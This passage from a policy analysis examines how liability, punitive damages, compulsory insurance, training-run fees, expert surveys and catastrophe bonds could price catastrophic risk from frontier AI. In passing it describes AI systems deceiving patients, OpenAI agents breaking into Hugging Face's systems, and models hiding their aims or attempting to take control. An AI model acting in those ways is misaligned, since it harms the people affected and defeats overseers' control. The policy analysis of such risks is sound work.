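The elasticities measure how closely an injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, the elasticity is 0.2.

Suppose the same system also injured 100 other patients by miscalculating their doses, again at $100,000 each, and the elasticity for their injuries is 0.2. CT rises to $20 million and the average elasticity is 0.6. Each deceived patient then receives about $16.7 million and each of the others about $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion, because the elasticities only divide N among the plaintiffs. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.2, the developer would owe just as much, so a court would first have to screen out harms that had little to do with the catastrophe.

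### Expected harm or harm done?

Weil defines CT as the total *expected* compensable harm. But he also writes that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system has actually done, and his trial example uses the harm done. Expected and actual harm are equal only if the developer was certain to cause that harm.

Suppose that, before the trial began, the system had a 10 per cent chance of deceiving patients and causing the $10 million of harm. The expected compensable harm was therefore $1 million.

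| | CT is the harm done ($10 million) | CT is the expected harm ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for each patient | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total if patients are harmed | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected payment before the trial | $200 million | $2 billion |

If the chance of the near miss is q, the developer's expected payment is q × N under the harm-done version and q × N/q, or N, under the expected-harm version. Weil told AXRP that his scheme needs a high probability of a near miss before the catastrophe. That is true of the harm-done version, because its expected payment approaches N only as q approaches 1.

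The choice also affects what a developer gains by preventing near misses. Suppose a developer halved the chance of harming patients but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged. In the harm-done version, its expected punitive damages would fall from $200 million to $100 million. In the expected-harm version, the award would double to $40 billion, so its expected punitive damages would stay at $2 billion. Weil claims that a developer can't reduce its expected punitive damages by preventing only the small harms, unless it eliminates them entirely. That is true only if CT means expected harm, and juries would then have to estimate how likely the clinical trial was to go wrong, knowing for certain only that it did.

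### One chance in a million

Weil also considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At the earlier figure of $10 million a life, or $80 quadrillion for everyone alive, N is $80 billion.

Weil told AXRP that a developer might take that risk for a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion. On average, the gamble would earn the developer $50 billion and cost the world $80 billion, so a developer that expected to pay the $80 billion would turn it down.

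But $80 billion is four times the most that Trout thought a single company could insure. Weil said in the interview that he understood policies to reach about $10 billion. The award would be even larger if the risk were higher or near misses were less likely.

| Chance of extinction | Award if CT is the harm done | Award if CT is the expected harm and a near miss had a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $800 billion |
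| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $80 trillion |

Anthropic could pay the smallest of these awards from its cash. Its entire value on its first day of trading, $2 trillion, would not cover any award in the bottom row. If near misses had a 10 per cent chance, a company worth $2 trillion would have an expected payout of at most $200 billion. It would bear the full charge only for extinction risks of up to 2.5 in a million.

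Weil accepts that a 50 per cent risk of existential catastrophe would produce an award too large to collect, and contrasts it with risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. But at $10 million a life, even a 1 in 100 risk of extinction would produce an award of $800 trillion, more than all the world's households own. A developer that created that risk would be judgment-proof against the punitive damages too, so cutting the risk to 0.5 per cent would save it nothing. His remedy therefore works only for smaller risks of extinction, and for larger risks of lesser catastrophes such as the $1 trillion one in his example.

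Existing law could also produce an award of zero. In almost every American state, relatives can sue for what they lost through a death, but nobody can recover damages for what the life was worth to the person who died. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, there would be no bereaved relatives and no hospital bills. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would award nothing, but he still wants legislatures to change the rule.

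### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

The patients can't collect punitive damages unless the developer is liable. Under the usual rule, negligence, they would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, which is hard while nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Courts also look at how carefully someone acted rather than whether the activity was justified, so when a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether he was drunk or speeding, not whether his trip was worth the danger. Weil expects them to be equally reluctant to ask whether a developer should have released its model.

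Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI. The law already imposes it on abnormally dangerous activities, and *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil thinks courts have the power to add frontier AI to these activities but probably won't do so by default.

Gilrein (2026), in testimony for the technology trade group TechNet, objects that strict liability, which applies regardless of care, removes the incentive to invest in safety. But a developer that has to pay for every injury saves money by preventing injuries, even though taking care is no longer a defence in court. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises the more serious objection that strict liability could make insurance against injury much more expensive and so hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

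Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A regulator would set the amount by estimating the worst harm a model could do. The developer could release the model only if an insurer would cover it at an affordable price, or if investors would supply enough capital for the developer to insure itself.

Like Trout, Weil expects premiums to restrain developers whose leaders underestimate the danger, and he gave Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as an example. But in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance would probably not work alone, because without liability companies wouldn't bear the costs they impose on others.

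Insurers in 2026 don't sell enough cover to meet a $10 billion requirement, so a regulator that imposed one would in effect be making developers insure themselves. Anthropic could do that, but a start-up with a less dangerous model might not be able to. Weil would rather accept this than cap liability as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not a frontier model, so AI developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves or through private insurers.

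### What courts allow

Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the developer in the trial example may have shown neither. Weil thinks state courts could drop this requirement but doubts they will, since they haven't followed Polinsky and Shavell.

The Supreme Court also limits the size of punitive awards under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) it struck down an award of $2 million to a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it held that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil's patients would receive punitive damages of 200 times their compensation. If they received nine times their compensation instead, they would get $90 million in total, or 4.5 per cent of the $2 billion.

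An older case supports Weil's proposal. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages to a company that had lost $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost it millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all of N is possible harm to such people.

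Weil replies that legislation would give developers fair warning of the penalty, which might remove much of the due process concern. This answers the objection in *Gore* well, since the Court stressed that BMW had no warning of so severe a penalty, but it doesn't address the objection in *Philip Morris*, which concerns whose injuries the jury may count.

State law creates another problem. California and New York bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so that wrongdoers bear the punishment themselves. Delaware and many other states allow it, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. If California's rule applied to the clinical trial, the insurer would owe $10 million and the developer would owe the $2 billion. The insurer would then have no financial reason to care about the catastrophe, so compulsory insurance wouldn't correct a developer's optimism about it. A legislature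 that adopted Weil's scheme could lift the ban in the same law. The case for the ban is also weaker when a developer owes the money without having acted maliciously.

### Bills without punitive damages

Weil was still presenting strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages together in a February 2026 talk listed by Harvard College (2026). Of these, recent bills include only strict liability.

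The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, if its AI system injured someone by acting in a way that would be negligent, tortious or criminal in a human. The developer would not be liable if the user had intended the conduct or caused it through negligence, or if the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. Weil called the 2025 version a "balanced, innovation-friendly bill" in an Assembly press release. Under the 2026 bill, the deceived patients in Weil's example could probably recover their $10 million, but the bill has no provisions on punitive damages or insurance. In March 2026 a committee recommended holding it for further study, according to BillTrack50.

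The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability only after a catastrophe. Its thresholds include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage within a year. The clinical trial would meet none of these. The bill would therefore hold developers strictly liable for the losses they are least able to pay, but not for the near misses for which Weil wants them to pay punitive damages instead.

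A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would instead protect frontier developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to cause harm on a similar scale. OpenAI supports the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

### Can a jury estimate N?

Trout expects juries to improvise their estimates of the uninsurable risk, and he expects those estimates to vary widely. If so, developers would learn little from the awards about which risks to reduce, and might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research. Trout would rather have developers pay advance fees based on a survey of experts.

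Weil suggests that technical researchers could help by testing models. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if it were capable. If those chances were 10 per cent and 2 per cent for the clinical trial system, multiplying them would give the 0.2 per cent in his example. Adding up the expected harm from all the pathways the researchers identified would give a minimum for N, because they might have missed some.

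He also argues that regulators need the same estimates to decide how strict to be, and have to make them before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how one system failed. But N is what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it deployed the system, so although the failure may show what the developer should have known, the jury must not treat the risk as higher merely because something went wrong.

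The economist Robin Hanson proposed leaving juries less discretion by setting punitive damages with a fixed formula. The damages would rise with the number of danger signs the system had shown from a checklist. Weil finds the formula arbitrary, and points out that many of the signs, such as whether a system improves itself, don't have yes-or-no answers.

Weil isn't very worried about erratic juries, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But high and low awards balance out only if developers can pay the high ones. Suppose the correct award is $80 billion, and half of juries would award $8 billion while the other half would award $152 billion. The average award would be correct, but a developer that can pay only $100 billion would pay an average of $54 billion, which is too little.

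### Hidden near misses

Weil worries that developers might eliminate the small harms that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The expected-harm version of his formula removes most of the incentive to do this, provided that juries notice how unlikely the small harms have become. A developer could also conceal a near miss or pay the victims to keep quiet. The clinical trial's developer could offer each patient $5 million, fifty times the value of her injury, and still save three quarters of the $2 billion.

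Large awards would also give victims and their lawyers a strong reason to look for near misses. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power instead of suing. Under Weil's rule, a jury that put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 could have awarded Hugging Face the same amount in cash. Weil has suggested that perhaps not all of the punitive damages should go to the plaintiff, but the smaller the plaintiff's share, the less a developer would have to pay a victim to keep quiet.

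An accident that injures nobody would produce no award, however close it came to catastrophe, because CP would be zero. If OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the internet and touched no one else's computers, nobody outside the company could have sued.

### Catastrophes without near misses

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that his scheme fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. If the clinical trial had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming patients, the award would have to be $2 trillion for the developer's expected payment to equal N. If the chance were zero, the developer would pay nothing.

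Weil defended the scheme on AXRP, saying it doesn't need many near misses. If a statute makes the penalty clear, expecting to be penalised for a near miss may be enough to change what developers do. He thinks some dangerous systems would reveal themselves, either because they cared only about a narrow task or because they tried to take control too early and failed. Even if one system would never have a near miss, a slightly different version might, and a developer can't be sure which one it has built.

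That is plausible for systems that act on their own in many places, as OpenAI's agents did, but less so for a system capable enough to hide its aims until it can succeed, or for a customer who uses a model to make a pathogen. Most failed attempts to make a pathogen would injure nobody, so the first lawsuit might not come until after a pandemic. Compulsory insurance wouldn't solve this problem, because an insurer that expected no near misses would expect no claims for punitive damages either. Weil acknowledges that developers and insurers who are confident there will be no near misses could rationally take too much risk.

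## Charges paid before any harm: levies, indemnity fees and catastrophe bonds

A government could also charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before any near miss occurs. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a polluter should pay a charge equal to the harm it does to other people. When the harm is uncertain, the charge is its probability multiplied by its size. If training a model creates a 0.1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion loss, the developer would owe $10 billion.

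Suppose a precaution would halve that chance. The developer's charge would fall by $5 billion, which is also what the precaution is worth to everyone else, so the developer buys it if it costs less than that. If the remaining charge is still more than the model would earn, the developer doesn't train the model.

The charge gives the developer the same reason to be careful however the government spends the money, even if it spends it on roads. The charge therefore works even against extinction, because the developer pays beforehand, when the government can still collect.

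Bankruptcy doesn't weaken the charge much either. Under liability alone, a developer with $100 billion in assets and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would pay an average of only $100 million. The charge is $10 billion, which the developer can pay. The government also needs no capital, provided it doesn't promise to compensate anyone. An insurer that promised to pay the $10 trillion, and gave investors the 10 per cent return assumed earlier, would have to charge about $918 billion.

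A government that also holds developers liable should subtract the damages they already expect to pay from the charge. For example, a developer that would lose its entire $2 trillion value in the catastrophe already faces an expected loss of $2 billion, so its charge should be $8 billion instead of $10 billion.

### What the nuclear fee rewarded

Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators paid the government an indemnity fee for its promise to cover losses above their private insurance. Trout explains that the government set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed rates. At $30 a megawatt, for example, a 3,000-megawatt reactor would owe $90,000 however well its owner trained the staff. An operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller reactor, so Trout concludes that the fee can't have encouraged any other kind of care.

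Trout and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest profit. No American accident has used up the private insurance, so the profit isn't good evidence that the fee matched the risk.

### A fee for each training run

Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program would keep the nuclear idea of an indemnity fee but try to make it follow the risk. It would work in these steps:

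1. The law makes the program compulsory for any developer that trains a model above a threshold of "effective compute", which is the number of computing operations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. A government agency puts a cost on each type of disaster.
3. At regular intervals, perhaps yearly, the agency asks experts how likely each disaster is for a model trained on a given amount of compute. The experts include the developers themselves.
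4. The agency sets a scale of fees from the answers and keeps it fixed until the next survey.
5. Developers pay the fee for each training run, and may train a frontier model only if they took part in the last survey.
6. The government covers the claims if a disaster happens. In the meantime, it spends the fees on AI programs that benefit the public, including safety research.

Suppose the experts estimate that one level of compute carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion pandemic and a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion infrastructure failure. The fee would be $10 billion for the pandemic and $1 billion for the infrastructure failure, or $11 billion in total.

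Trout prefers a survey to government inspections because it should be cheaper and because developers could reveal how worried they are without revealing how their models work. But a fee based on compute has much the same defect as one based on megawatts, because two developers that use equal amounts of compute would pay the same however careful each was. Either could lower its fee only by making the whole industry look safer. The survey could instead include questions about each developer by name, and Trout does mention individualised fees, but his sample question covers only compute.

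A developer that pays before training also pays before anyone can test the model, so safeguards added later would not reduce its fee. It would pay the same fee whether it kept the model in the laboratory or released it to the public. A partial refund after testing, or a further charge on release, would help with both problems.

In 2026 Trout and colleagues suggested a looser bargain, in which the government promises to cover the largest losses and asks for something in return, such as security requirements, transparency rules or payments from developers towards managing the disruption AI causes.

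### Paying experts to be honest

Paying experts for accurate forecasts of a catastrophe is difficult. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. If the firm won't pay for the forecast until next quarter, the employee has an incentive to say zero, because she collects nothing if the firm fails. An expert forecasting human extinction has the same incentive.

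Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays experts immediately by comparing their answers with one another. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed it for questions whose true answer nobody can check. Each expert chooses from a list of answers and also predicts what share of the experts will choose each one. Cvitanic, Prelec and colleagues give a formula for the score that is equivalent to this:

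score = ln(x̄ₖ/ŷₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ × ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the answer the expert chose, x̄ is the share of experts who chose an answer, ŷ is the geometric mean of all the experts' predictions of that share, and y is her own prediction. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than the experts predicted. The second term penalizes poor prediction, and is zero if she predicted every share exactly.

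Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000. They all predict that 25 per cent will say yes, but 50 per cent do. (*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011) uses the same percentages to illustrate a "surprisingly common" answer.) Each expert who said yes earns ln(0.50/0.25), or 0.69, and each who said no earns ln(0.50/0.75), or −0.41. Everyone also loses 0.14 for the inaccurate prediction, which leaves 0.55 for a yes and −0.55 for a no. Scores always add up to zero, so the agency would also have to pay a fixed fee to ensure that nobody lost money.

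Honest answers have higher expected scores because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the experts initially think it equally likely that 60 per cent or 20 per cent of them will judge the risk to be high. An expert who judges it high should now give the 60 per cent case a 75 per cent probability, and predict that half of her colleagues agree with her. One who judges it low should predict that only a third will say high. If everyone else is honest, an expert's expected scores from the first part of the formula are as follows.

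| Expert's real opinion | Expected score for answering "high" | Expected score for answering "low" |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| The risk is low | −0.28 | 0.05 |

### What could go wrong with the survey

The example assumes that the experts started from the same beliefs and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Lehmann cites survey data in which people's starting beliefs often differ widely, and AI risk looks like such a case. An expert who thinks the risk is low, but that her colleagues are more alarmed than they realise, would expect to gain by answering "high".

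Experts can also count on honesty earning them the most only if the other experts are honest. They could agree on a false answer and earn at least as much. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related method, where participants soon learned to coordinate on false reports, while people paid a flat fee told the truth more often. Coordination was unusually easy because the participants played a very simple game many times, but frontier developers would also interact repeatedly, since they would all take part in every survey.

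The method also needs a large pool of respondents. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) mentions a case in which it fails with three. Most of the pool would therefore have to be independent experts, who know less than the developers about unreleased models. The paper also notes that an expert's penalty has no limit if she predicts that nobody will choose an answer.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk because they want lower fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its individual fee. He would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and stop participants from surveying the experts privately beforehand. These measures deal fairly well with a developer acting alone, but less well with five developers that share the same incentive and have many lawful reasons to talk to each other.

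Trout says that the available studies agree with the theory, though he wants more of them. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such methods, calls the evidence "sparse and generally weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them in policy. In most of the experiments on the truth serum, researchers simply told people that honesty would earn them the most money. Participants did become somewhat more honest, but this may show only that they believed the researchers. The result may not carry over to a developer's staff, who would read the formula themselves.

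Simpler methods might do as well. Lehmann describes a trial with 1,284 people in which one group earned more by matching the forecasts of superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. This group was nearly as accurate as another that was paid according to what happened. But researchers could check the answers to the trial's questions, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

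### Matched funding for safety research

Trout would return some of the fees to developers as support for safety research, which they underfund because it also benefits their rivals. He proposes a matching formula called quadratic financing, under which a project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If one developer gives $100 million, the project gets $100 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $25 million each, the project gets $400 million, of which the government pays $300 million. Support from several developers suggests that the research is useful to all of them.

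The formula is easy to abuse. A developer that passed its $100 million through four apparently separate companies would collect the same $300 million. Trout acknowledges that the government would have to guard against this and against developers that trade contributions. He expects projects to need little vetting. That seems optimistic, because developers might all want to fund "safety" research that mainly makes their products easier to sell.

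Returning the money doesn't undo the charge, as long as the grants a developer receives don't rise with the fees it pays.

### Pricing a virus experiment

In 2012 several research groups published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. The US government later paused funding for such work and commissioned a study of its risks and benefits. The consultants quantified the risk of an accident but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

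Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed adding the expected harm from research to its price. Suppose a $2 million experiment has a 1 in 10 million chance of starting a pandemic that kills one million people. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 million. The funder would treat it as a $3 million experiment and decide whether the science was worth $3 million, without estimating the benefits in dollars.

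Insurers could set the price, if the law made laboratories liable and required them to hold cover, or a public body could assess the risk and collect the charge. Farquhar and his co-authors think insurers would have a stronger financial reason to estimate the risk of accidents correctly. A public body could also charge for the risk of misuse, because it wouldn't have to prove afterwards which paper a terrorist had read. Not needing such proof would also matter for an AI-assisted pandemic.

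They use the 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth virus in England to show who pays at present. The virus escaped from a site at Pirbright because of poorly maintained drains. Nobody could show that a particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and shoppers bore the cost.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Weil about near misses. They worry that laboratories will stop reporting accidents if a report raises their costs, and suggest leaving recent accidents out of the calculation. Trout's survey would have this problem. After OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, experts would probably have raised their estimates for developers like it, and OpenAI would have paid more because it reported the incident. But leaving the incident out would discard some of the best evidence available. Compulsory reporting would be a better answer, if regulators could enforce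 it.

The proposal suits grant funding better than it suits companies. A funder with a fixed budget compares projects by their value to society, whereas a frontier developer compares the charge with its own profits. The government can also raise the funder's budget so that total research doesn't fall.

### Bonds with a safety score

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose catastrophe bonds for frontier developers, which would let investors set part of the price. As with other catastrophe bonds, investors would deposit money in advance and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happened. In return, the developer would pay them a yearly coupon.

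The coupon would have a base rate and a surcharge that depended on the developer's score on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", which independent assessors would compile from safety tests and audits. The developer would pay the coupon every year whether or not anything went wrong, as it would a Pigouvian charge.

Reti and Weil assume that investors in a catastrophe bond would lose an expected 2 per cent of their money a year. They add four to six times that amount because investors want a higher return for taking on unfamiliar risks, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their payments would cover the coupon on $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

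At first, the bonds would pay at most 0.005 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. They would also give developers only a small incentive to improve their scores. A developer whose better score cut its coupon from 14 to 10 per cent on $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year, which might pay for some audits but not for a precaution that costs billions.

The bond also needs a trigger for payment. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might not indicate a real catastrophe. Using total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but it would make payment depend less on each developer's carelessness. Reti and Weil suggest a combination, in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides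 whether to release it.

Trout and colleagues' objection that investors know too little about frontier models applies here too. Reti and Weil respond with the index, together with compulsory disclosure and audits. But if investors get their information from the index, bond prices will reflect the assessors' opinion of the risk more than the market's own estimate.

Reti and Weil also argue that if nobody would buy a bond at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators thought. But investors might also refuse because they didn't understand the bond, or didn't want to lose money on it in the same week that their technology shares collapsed. Reti and Weil recognise the second problem and suggest that investors could bet against technology shares at the same time. As with Caplan's bet, the chance of extinction wouldn't affect the bond's price.

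### A charge larger than a developer's revenue

The bonds' charge would probably be too small to matter, while a full Pigouvian charge could exceed a developer's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $67 billion and OpenAI's was about $40 billion. The table uses the earlier $80 quadrillion value for human extinction.

| Chance of the loss | Charge for a $10 trillion loss | Charge for extinction |
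|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $800 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $80 trillion |

Either company could pay any charge in the middle column. A charge for even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would exceed either company's yearly revenue and so come close to banning the model. If the estimate is right, that may be the correct result. But revenue understates what a model is worth to society, because customers often gain more than they pay and other people benefit from discoveries made with it. A government that charged developers for all the harm, without crediting them for benefits they can't sell, would stop some models worth the risk.

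The estimates are the larger problem. The experts who assessed reactor accidents in 1957 disagreed by a factor of 10,000, more than the difference between the top and bottom rows. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) weighs the benefits of science against the dangers of advanced biotechnology, and shows how much can depend on the choice of expert. If superforecasters' much lower estimates of extinction risk are right, only someone who placed an extremely high value on humanity's distant future would want to avoid the risk.

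Even an agency that trusted all its experts equally would have to decide how to combine their estimates. Suppose half of them put the chance of a $10 trillion loss at 1 in 1,000 and half at 1 in 1 million. The ordinary average gives a charge of about $5 billion, while the geometric mean gives about $316 million. The ordinary average correctly measures expected harm if each expert is equally likely to be right, but nearly the whole charge then comes from the more worried half's estimate.

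A developer could also avoid a fee on training runs by training abroad. Farquhar and his co-authors think many scientists would rather stay at leading laboratories than move to escape a charge, and they suggest that journals could ask for proof of insurance. But a developer facing a $10 billion bill has more reason to leave than a scientist does, and it doesn't need to publish in journals. The government could instead charge developers for selling a model within its borders, wherever they trained it. That charge would be harder to avoid in a market as large as the United States, but it would miss models that cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did.

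### When a limit is better

A government that can't set a sensible charge might prefer to limit computing power or refuse licences to unsafe developers. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked when a regulator should set a price rather than order a quantity. The two give the same result if the regulator has perfect information. They differ when it doesn't know what compliance will cost, because it then can't predict the quantity a price will produce or the cost an order will impose.

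His formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″)/(2 × C″²)

For AI safety, σ² measures how unsure the regulator is about the cost of additional safety. C″ is how quickly that cost rises as developers add more safety, and B″ is how quickly the benefit of additional safety changes. B″ is negative because that benefit falls as developers add more. A charge is better than a limit if the cost changes faster than the benefit, and worse if the cost changes more slowly.

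Suppose a model could have ten safeguards. Each costs either $80 million or $120 million, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. The government can charge $100 million for each missing safeguard or require all ten. The table gives the average gain to society, after subtracting the cost of the safeguards.

| What the safeguards prevent | Charge of $100 million for each one missing | Rule requiring all ten |
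|---|---|---|
| $100 million of expected harm each | $100 million | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion if all ten are in place, otherwise nothing | $350 million | $500 million |

In the top row, the charge is better than the rule because the developer installs safeguards only when they are worth their cost. In the bottom row, an attacker needs only one gap, and under the charge the developer leaves all ten open whenever safeguards turn out to be expensive. If the government raised the charge to $150 million, the developer would install all ten safeguards whether they were cheap or expensive, just as it would under the rule.

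Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price might bring too few aircraft, which would be a disaster, so ordering the required number is better.

A charge therefore suits harms that grow steadily with use, such as ordinary errors by AI agents. A limit or licence works better when crossing a threshold is dangerous, such as releasing a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, especially if the developer publishes the model and can't recall it.

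Disagreement about the size of the harm doesn't favour a limit in the same way because, as Weitzman points out, choosing the right quantity takes the same information as choosing the right price. A regulator that can't tell whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million will struggle to set either a charge or a computing limit. But Weitzman notes that a pass-or-fail test can be much cheaper than continuous measurement, as when inspectors check whether a mine has installed pollution controls instead of measuring what seeps into the ground. An AI regulator could more easily check whether a developer has secured its model against theft than estimate how much this lowers the chance of a pandemic.

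Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the same rule determines whether each government should set a price or a quantity when pollution crosses borders and governments respond to one another. To get this result, he assumes that each government's uncertainties are independent of the others'. That is doubtful for AI, because developers in different countries use similar methods, and a safeguard that proves expensive in one country will probably be expensive in the others.

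A government could also combine licensing with a charge, refusing a licence to any developer without the essential safeguards and charging the rest for the remaining risk. It would still need to estimate that risk, but an underestimate would do less damage because developers could not skip those safeguards by paying the charge.
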